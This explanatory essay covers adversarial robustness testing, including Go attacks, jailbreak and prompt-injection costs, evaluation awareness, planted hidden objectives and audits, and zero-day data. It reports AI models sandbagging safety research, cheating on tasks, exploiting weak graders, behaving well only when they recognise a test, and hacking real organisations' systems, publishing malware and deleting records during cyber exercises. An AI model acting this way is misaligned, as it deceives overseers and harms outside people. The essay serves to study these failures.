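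The board game Go gives a defence favourable conditions, since the rules are fixed, the attacker has few possible moves, and the best programs play far better than any human. But researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in 97% of games. It won by building positions around a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged, and otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later tried three defences and trained new opponents against each.

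KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. The original opponent then never won, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it won 92% of games. That training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another opponent won 91% of games with a quite different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

Tseng and colleagues next put KataGo through nine rounds in which an opponent looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. They then trained a separate opponent that had played none of the intermediate versions, starting from a copy of the original attacker made before it had learned the ring attack. Using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, this opponent found its own form of the ring attack and won 81% of games. The nine rounds had not taught KataGo a general defence, even though people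 can easily explain one to a beginner.

In those games KataGo's search made 512 visits to possible positions before each move, which is enough for superhuman play. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost only 4% of games to the same opponent. But the opponent from the ninth round, which had trained for longer, won 42% of games even when KataGo made 65,536 visits. The 4% loss rate therefore reflects the limits of one attacker more than the strength of the defence.

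The third defence was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network. The original attacker, which had never practised against it, won 2.5% of games. After practice it won 78%, even though the program was now making 128 times as many visits per move. An attacker that the defender has never met can therefore have already practised against that defender. The separate opponent from the second experiment needed the equivalent of 500 days of practice on one graphics chip to win more than 60% of games against a KataGo making 256 visits per move. If an attacker practised that much against a hosted product, the company would have a chance to notice.

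Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power might eventually produce a Go program that withstands them all.

### Will it hold for the first few tries?

A defence that can be beaten with unlimited attempts may still stop the first few, and the failed attempts may expose the attacker. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people beat MELON, but at most 2.4% of their submissions worked on any of the six models in that test. A company that could block an attacker after a few suspicious failures would care more about that low success rate than about whether someone eventually succeeded.

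Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads the company to detect and block the attacker with probability d. Then

chance of success before detection = s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If 1% of attempts succeed and the company never notices failures, the attacker is certain to get through eventually. If it notices one failure in ten, the attacker's chance falls to 9%, and if it notices half of them, to 2%. But if 100 independent attackers each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%. These figures assume that attackers don't improve, can't return under a new name and haven't practised elsewhere.

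The number of queries an attack needs can therefore matter as much as whether it works. If a company notices one failed query in ten, an attacker who needs 13 queries has a 28% chance of getting that far undetected, while one who needs 110 has a chance of about one in 100,000. Those two numbers of queries are the lowest and highest medians in the table of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

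Averages can hide the fastest attackers, who matter most when a breach is terminal. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that beat a defence made on average 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The standard deviations across teams were 426 and 948, so some teams must have needed far fewer submissions than the average.

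Some newer tests take alarms into account. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attackers at most ten rounds of practice and, where a defence raises alarms, requires the harmful action to happen before the first one. A defence can also compare each query with earlier ones, so that a run of near misses looks suspicious. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) shows how such a record can hinder an attacker's search, but concludes that defences that use clustering won't prevent these attacks. Some successful attacks also involve few failures to notice. More than half of the successful tree searches that Franco ran against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 worked at the first step.

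### What an attack costs

Counting queries treats all attempts as equally expensive, although some need far more computing power than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure cost by the number of arithmetic operations. Each time a language model processes text, it performs roughly

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Adding up the operations of the target, the attacker's own model and the judge gives the cost of an attack. The main measure is the average cost at which half of the harmful requests have succeeded. Cryptographers use a similar idea, the work factor, which is the effort needed to break a system.

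The researchers tried three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models. An attack that computes a working string of characters took about 20 times as much effort on a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters as on one with half a billion. Attacks using simple ready-made templates took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the easier method, so the larger model is only slightly better protected, despite the twentyfold increase.

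Extra safety training on a Qwen3 model also had mixed effects. Within ten steps, it cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for attacks that another language model rewrote after each failure. But the success rate of calculated strings rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training had used attacks in ordinary language. A developer who tested only attacks of that kind would have considered the training a clear improvement.

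Even the slowest attacks needed little computing time. A run of calculated strings against 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics chip, or one to three minutes per request, which would not deter someone who wants a dangerous answer. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence that a cluster of chips can break in a day doesn't offer the kind of security that good cryptography does. A determined attacker would probably need even less time, because the study that measured these times used no attacks designed for a particular defence. It also used budgets of only ten queries, so it can't show what longer campaigns would achieve.

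A fair comparison of attack effort also needs a baseline. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the plain request as many tries as the attack gets. Otherwise a researcher may credit the attack with a success that repeating the plain request would have produced.

### What a failed attack is worth

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack proves a defence can be beaten, while a defender has to show that no attack works. But the attack proves this only for an attacker with the same access and number of tries, so a break that took 800 private queries doesn't show that a stranger would succeed on the first day.

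*AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated test that redesigns its attacks for whatever defence a developer installs. It reports results from single runs without margins of error, because one success is enough to show that a defence can be broken. A single failed run proves much less, since the next one might succeed. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the human contestants on 29 scenarios. The search broke 20, and at least one person broke each of the other nine, which a developer using only the search would have wrongly passed.

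Failed attempts to break a defence are better evidence of its strength when many skilled people made them, knew how the defence worked and had good reason to succeed. One defence tested this way is training image programs on attacked pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still holding up after more than a decade in which attackers broke many other proposed defences. But it gives only limited protection against other kinds of attack and makes the programs less accurate on ordinary pictures.

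## Testing an AI that may itself be the adversary

In the attack experiments described so far, somebody outside the model was trying to make it fail. When the safeguard under test is the model's own alignment, the model itself could be the adversary. A model with bad aims might recognise a test, behave well during it, and act on its aims later. The one-attempt argument depends on this possibility, which also matters for weaker models because developers decide what to release partly based on how models behave in tests.

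Some recent models have shown some of the skills an adversarial AI would need. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) lists several cases, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately doing poorly at safety research and GLM-5.3 reasoning about how its actions would affect its training. The models gave benign motives. GLM-5.3, for instance, cited the risk that dishonest shortcuts could spoil the training data. But a model with bad aims could use the same skills and give the same explanation.

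### What a passed test is worth

A test result is evidence about a model's motives only if good and bad motives would tend to produce different results. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass, if motives are good) / P(pass, if motives are bad)

After an AI passes a test, the developer multiplies the earlier odds that its motives are good by the ratio of a well-motivated AI's chance of passing to a badly motivated AI's chance. If the ratio is 1, the developer has learned nothing about its motives.

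Suppose a model with good motives always passes. A model with bad motives recognises the test with probability r and then behaves well. If it doesn't recognise the test, it misbehaves with probability m. It fails only if it both misses the test and misbehaves, so

P(pass, if motives are bad) = 1 − (1 − r) × m

Suppose the developer initially sees a 10% chance that the model has bad motives, and m is one half. If a bad model never recognises tests, each pass doubles the odds that the motives are good. Ten independent passes multiply those odds by 1,024, leaving about a one-in-9,200 chance of bad motives. If a bad model recognises nine tests in ten, each pass multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Ten passes then lower the chance of bad motives from 10% to about 6%.

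Even that is probably too generous, because a model that has learned what tests look like will tend to recognise most of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the bad model recognises all the developer's tests and a 10% chance that it recognises none. Then the combined ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, and the chance of bad motives stays above 9% however many tests the model passes.

In this example, a single failure would prove bad motives. Real failures are less conclusive, because a model with good motives may do things in a scenario it thinks is fictional that it would not do in a real one. When a model recognises a test, both passes and failures can therefore be less informative.

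### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues (2025), was an early large measurement of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026).

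Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with twelve newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several versions old, so the best current models can probably do better.

The exact ranking is less certain. Every judge found Claude's answers in the real-use transcripts more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's, so which model had written the answers explained 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the questions also mattered. A fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models.

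Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, but a model could hide its ability by pretending to guess. The average score is also an imperfect measure of the risk from a model with bad aims, because such a model doesn't need to tell tests from real use every time. It could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only when the signs of real use were overwhelming.

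Developers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of every model it examined distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grows steadily with a model's size. In its system card (safety report) for Mythos 5, Anthropic said the model's evaluation awareness was significant and not always put into words.

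### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if the model would otherwise have behaved differently. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the researcher Neel Nanda, gives an example of a misleading perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had realised when it was being tested. Several research groups have since strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed, which is good evidence that the awareness was a cause of that behaviour.

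The newest figures on how often models act differently because they treat a situation as a test come from the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse, and is open to all users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An investigator examined each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

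cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no idea of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap. If awareness usually makes the model behave better, the audits make it look safer than it is, and if it usually makes the model behave worse, they do the opposite.

In an outside experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have flaws, and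 peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Fable 5.2 may therefore have improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Models that recognise a test can behave better or worse because of it. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two results. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert misbehaviour. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an artificial scenario, because it treated the scenario as a puzzle and the unethical act as the solution. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

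### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers can plant a bad aim in a model to test whether an audit would expose it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated judges in its training would reward, including things those judges were known to reward by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

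That was one flaw in one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted the flaws using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also trained every model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

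Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator and had ten guesses to find the flaw. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. Adding a second model that produced many varied prompts helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%. Tools for reading or altering the target's internal activity helped less. When the flaws came from documents and the confession training was mild, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One tool meant to make the target more honest lowered success across all the models to 22.3%.

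These results show that access to a model's internals does not help much by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often used a tool too little, or had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. The results don't contradict those of Marks and colleagues, whose successful teams could also search the training data.

How the researchers planted a flaw mattered even more than which tool the investigator used. With the best tool, the investigator found more than 80% of the flaws planted through documents, under every method of confession training. The tool helped only modestly with flaws planted through example conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared after the stronger confession training. Nobody knows which group a natural flaw would resemble, so neither result is a good estimate of how often an audit would find one.

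Researchers know which flaws they planted, so they can count how often an audit misses them. But someone had to think of each flaw first, and a flaw planted through short, targeted training may leave clearer traces than one that develops over a whole training run. A natural flaw might have no simple description, or might appear only in conditions that nobody has tried. The investigator in *AuditBench* also knew that there was something to find, whereas a developer auditing a new model wouldn't know this and would have to decide which of ten suspicions, if any, was correct.

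The test was also only partly blind, because the researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 flaws. As in a withheld-attack test, the results on the other eight would better indicate how well the tools work on unfamiliar flaws.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

A developer can make a test less informative by training the model on cases like it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model refused very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

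The rate was much lower, about 3%, when the transcripts also included ethical reasons for the choice, and nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, it raises the chance that a badly aligned model will pass.

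Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, is an example. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The training on similar dilemmas and the model's ability to recognise tests may both have contributed to the perfect score that Nanda described.

A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and the AI gave careful advice. The AI in these conversations had no goal to pursue and no chance to misbehave. This training reduced misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score on the separate audit.

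The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as without any training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

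The results support teaching a model why an action is wrong as well as showing it what to do. However, a model might recognise the separate audits as tests too. The experiments also used older models, whose basic training ended before the blackmail test was published. Newer models may have been trained on text about it.

Another experiment shows why good behaviour in training can mislead. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained different models on documents describing different sets of principles, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. A developer who knew only about the shared training could not have predicted which values a model would have.

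### Four tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. One outside company had built all the exercises. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking used in Anthropic's products.

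| Model | What happened | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's live database | Simulated |
| Unreleased research model | It broke into an outside system, then stopped | Part of a copy of the internet, until it realised that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
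| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It entered an outside system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

The damage was limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that check new software by installing it in isolation, and the site hosting the malicious software removed it within an hour. Anthropic found no sign that any model had hidden its actions, worked with other models or pursued a goal beyond its task. The early version of Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to quit the exercise, but the quit command didn't work.

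In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on.

The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model decided to publish the malicious software. With added signs that the target was real, it admitted this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise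 about 45% of the time. When told outright that the system was on the public internet, it never went ahead with the original plan.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Researchers usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model might behave well only when it notices a test. Here, two of the models instead treated the real internet as a simulation and acted as though nobody could get hurt. A model that makes this mistake can do the same damage as a dishonest one. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage the mistake, because so many training tasks really are simulations.

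Earlier tests had given little warning. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable in alignment to Opus 4.8, although it noted some reckless behaviour. The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra tasks that rewarded it for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version more useful, so it was the one Anthropic released. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

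Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the rules. The evaluation was therefore its first encounter with a model under these conditions, and real organisations were exposed to the result. When the company later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

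These percentages come from tests in which an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise outside tests. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which was true in these runs. Anthropic can't tell from the runs whether the models would have stopped if the systems had been real.

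The exercises in the July and September reports should have been sealed off from the internet, but that would not help with every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Anthropic has since added scenarios based on the incidents to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain. The incidents also made Anthropic less certain, so in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

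## What software security records show about unknown attacks

Developers choose the attacks in their own tests, so even good tests can't show how often real attackers find something the testers missed. Software security records help with this question, because researchers have used logs, malicious files and lists of repaired flaws to work out when attackers first used a flaw and how long it took anyone to notice. These records cover only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so they probably understate how long the best-hidden ones go unnoticed.

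### From mistake to repair

Most software flaws begin as a programmer's mistake, which may sit harmlessly in the code for years. If an attacker finds the flaw before the maker does, it becomes a zero-day. Once the maker learns of the flaw and publishes a fix, the fix protects only those who install it.

| Interval | What attackers can do | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| From the mistake to its first discovery | Nothing yet | Search the code before release |
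| From an attacker's discovery to the maker's | Attack chosen targets unnoticed | Watch for odd behaviour and limit what an intruder can reach |
| From the maker's discovery to a fix | Continue, with more attackers joining in if news gets out | Write and test fixes faster |
| From the fix to its installation | Attack anyone who has not updated | Install updates automatically |

A fix can reveal a flaw, because attackers can see what the maker changed. In 2025, at least two groups of attackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a fix existed. Three more groups used it after Microsoft released fixes in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

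### How long zero-days last

Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), measured how long attackers go unnoticed. They searched the security company Symantec's dated records of files downloaded by 11 million computers, looking for files that exploited known flaws and had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days, as eWeek reported. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

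Most victims may therefore be attacked after disclosure, even if the attack stayed secret for much longer than the fix takes to install. Suppose a secret attack hits one organisation a week for 312 days, or about 45 organisations. If disclosure raises the rate to 100 a week and organisations take five weeks to install the fix, another 500 are hit. Installing it within one week would spare 400 of those but would not help the first 45, which may include the most valuable targets.

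Flaws can stay secret for much longer than 312 days. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the collection's owners found it. The figure is higher partly because Ablon and Bogart counted from discovery, whether or not anyone was using the flaw in attacks.

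The RAND researchers also measured how often outsiders found the same flaws. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. These figures count only discoveries that became public, so they exclude flaws that two groups both found and kept secret.

At such low rates, a defender who finds and fixes one flaw usually hasn't removed the one an attacker is holding. Low overlap also suggests that many flaws remain. If two independent searchers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

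N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Two teams that each find 100 flaws, with five in common, should expect about 2,000 in all. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. But easy flaws tend to turn up on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat researchers, counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. Better detection could raise these totals as easily as more attacks could.

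Attackers have also become faster. The average time from a fix to the first exploitation was 63 days in 2018, Help Net Security reports, but Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days, or a week before the fix. A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if most flaws are first exploited after the fix. For example, if attackers first exploited nine flaws ten days after the fix and one flaw 160 days before it, the average would also be −7 days. But when attackers exploit a flaw before a fix exists, even installing the fix as soon as it is released is too late for the first victims.

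Defenders can sometimes catch a zero-day before attackers use it widely. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes was made with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that.

### Malware newer than the defence

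Antivirus testers have measured how a finished defence copes with later attacks. An antivirus program recognises known malicious software, or malware, from a list that its maker keeps updating, and uses general rules to spot malware not on the list. In a retrospective test, they stop the updates, collect malware that appears afterwards, and try it on the frozen program. The testing organisation AV-Comparatives ran such tests regularly. According to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009), it tried 16 frozen products on more than 23,000 samples gathered in a single week in a 2009 round, and eight earned the top rating.

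These tests are stricter than most withheld-attack tests on AI safeguards. Antivirus makers could not have tuned their programs to the samples, because the samples had not yet appeared. Some malware writers also test their malware against popular antivirus programs before releasing it, so the samples can include attacks adapted to the defence. But malware enters the test only after someone recognises it, so the tests miss anything that fools everybody. Much new malware is a variation on older malware, so a good score also partly reflects how little attackers changed.

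AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010), which used 23,237 samples, reported that antivirus makers often claimed far higher detection of new malware than the test found. It did not dismiss those claims as advertising. A maker and a tester can honestly get different results if they wait for different lengths of time or collect different malware.

Testers also had to count false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that Avira's product detected the most new malware by some margin in one 2009 test, but AV-Comparatives marked it down for false alarms. The top ratings went to products that balanced detection against false alarms, including those from Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), false alarms ranged from one for ESET to 16 for AhnLab. Another check, using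 200 common software packages, produced no further false alarms.

The latest test listed on AV-Comparatives' page *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015. These tests probably declined because antivirus programs had come to rely on checking suspicious files with the maker's servers, a connection that was switched off in the 2010 test. Results for disconnected programs became less and less representative of the products customers actually used. But a connected program can use reports from the first victims to protect everyone else, so testing it measures fast repair as well as first-encounter robustness, much like testing a jailbreak filter that the developer retrains after each new attack.

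Academic researchers often ignored the age of apps when they tested malware detectors. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues examined machine-learning detectors for Android malware. Other researchers had reported scores as high as 0.99 out of 1, but many had mixed old and new apps at random. A detector could then train on malware from 2016 and be scored on recognising malware from 2014.

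Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for testing malware detectors. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test. Harmless apps and malware must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector could score well just by telling old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, which was about 10% in their data.

The share of apps that are malware affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. If a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the apps are malware, but only about 67% are correct when a tenth are.

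The researchers also proposed a measure that takes account of a detector's decline. If f(k) is its score in month k after training, its score over N months is

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

AUT, or "area under time", is roughly the detector's average score over the whole period. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, while testing only in the first month would give 0.9. The researchers reran three published detectors under their rules, on 129,000 apps spanning three years, and found the earlier results had been inflated. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of jailbreaks also got worse with time.

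### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by October.

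Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, for security flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of these flaws Anthropic had reported by May and how many had fixes. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
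|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. Unfixed reports tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

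Some of those reports don't need a fix. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, and those may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Claude also seems to overrate the danger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

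The number of fixes is also uncertain. Anthropic keeps a ledger of individual findings as well as the dashboard, and in September Garrity found 202 fixes in the ledger but 421 on the dashboard. By November the ledger listed 217 and the dashboard 629. Delays may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and withholds details until a disclosure period ends. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. By either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

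Human capacity limits how fast software flaws get fixed. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Repair is faster when the people who find a flaw own the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Companies scanning their own code with Claude Opus 4.7 fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

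Even a finished fix can take a long time to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The developers have fixed it, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its owner or maker updates it.

Finding software flaws protects people only if defenders fix them before attackers use them. VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had discovered and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Project Glasswing may have helped defenders fix the others before attackers could use them, or attackers may not have wanted to use them.

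AI may also increase the low overlap RAND found, since attackers and defenders who use similar models will probably find similar flaws. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger by the time Anthropic reported them. More overlap would make each fix more likely to take a flaw away from an attacker, but it would also make waiting more dangerous. People who find a new flaw usually keep it secret for up to 90 days while the software's maker prepares a fix. In RAND's data, outsiders exposed fewer than one secret flaw in 100 within that time. If AI makes such rediscoveries much more common, 90 days may be too long.

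### Messages recorded before the switch

Updating a computer can stop future break-ins, but changing an encryption method doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The adversary can keep them and read them years later, once somebody finds a way to break the old method.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had come across weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public but plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

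They also wrote that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Their discovery shows how that trust can fail. As far as the public knew, these systems had survived until AI models searched for weaknesses in a way nobody had before. Someone may have broken them earlier in secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about the weaknesses.

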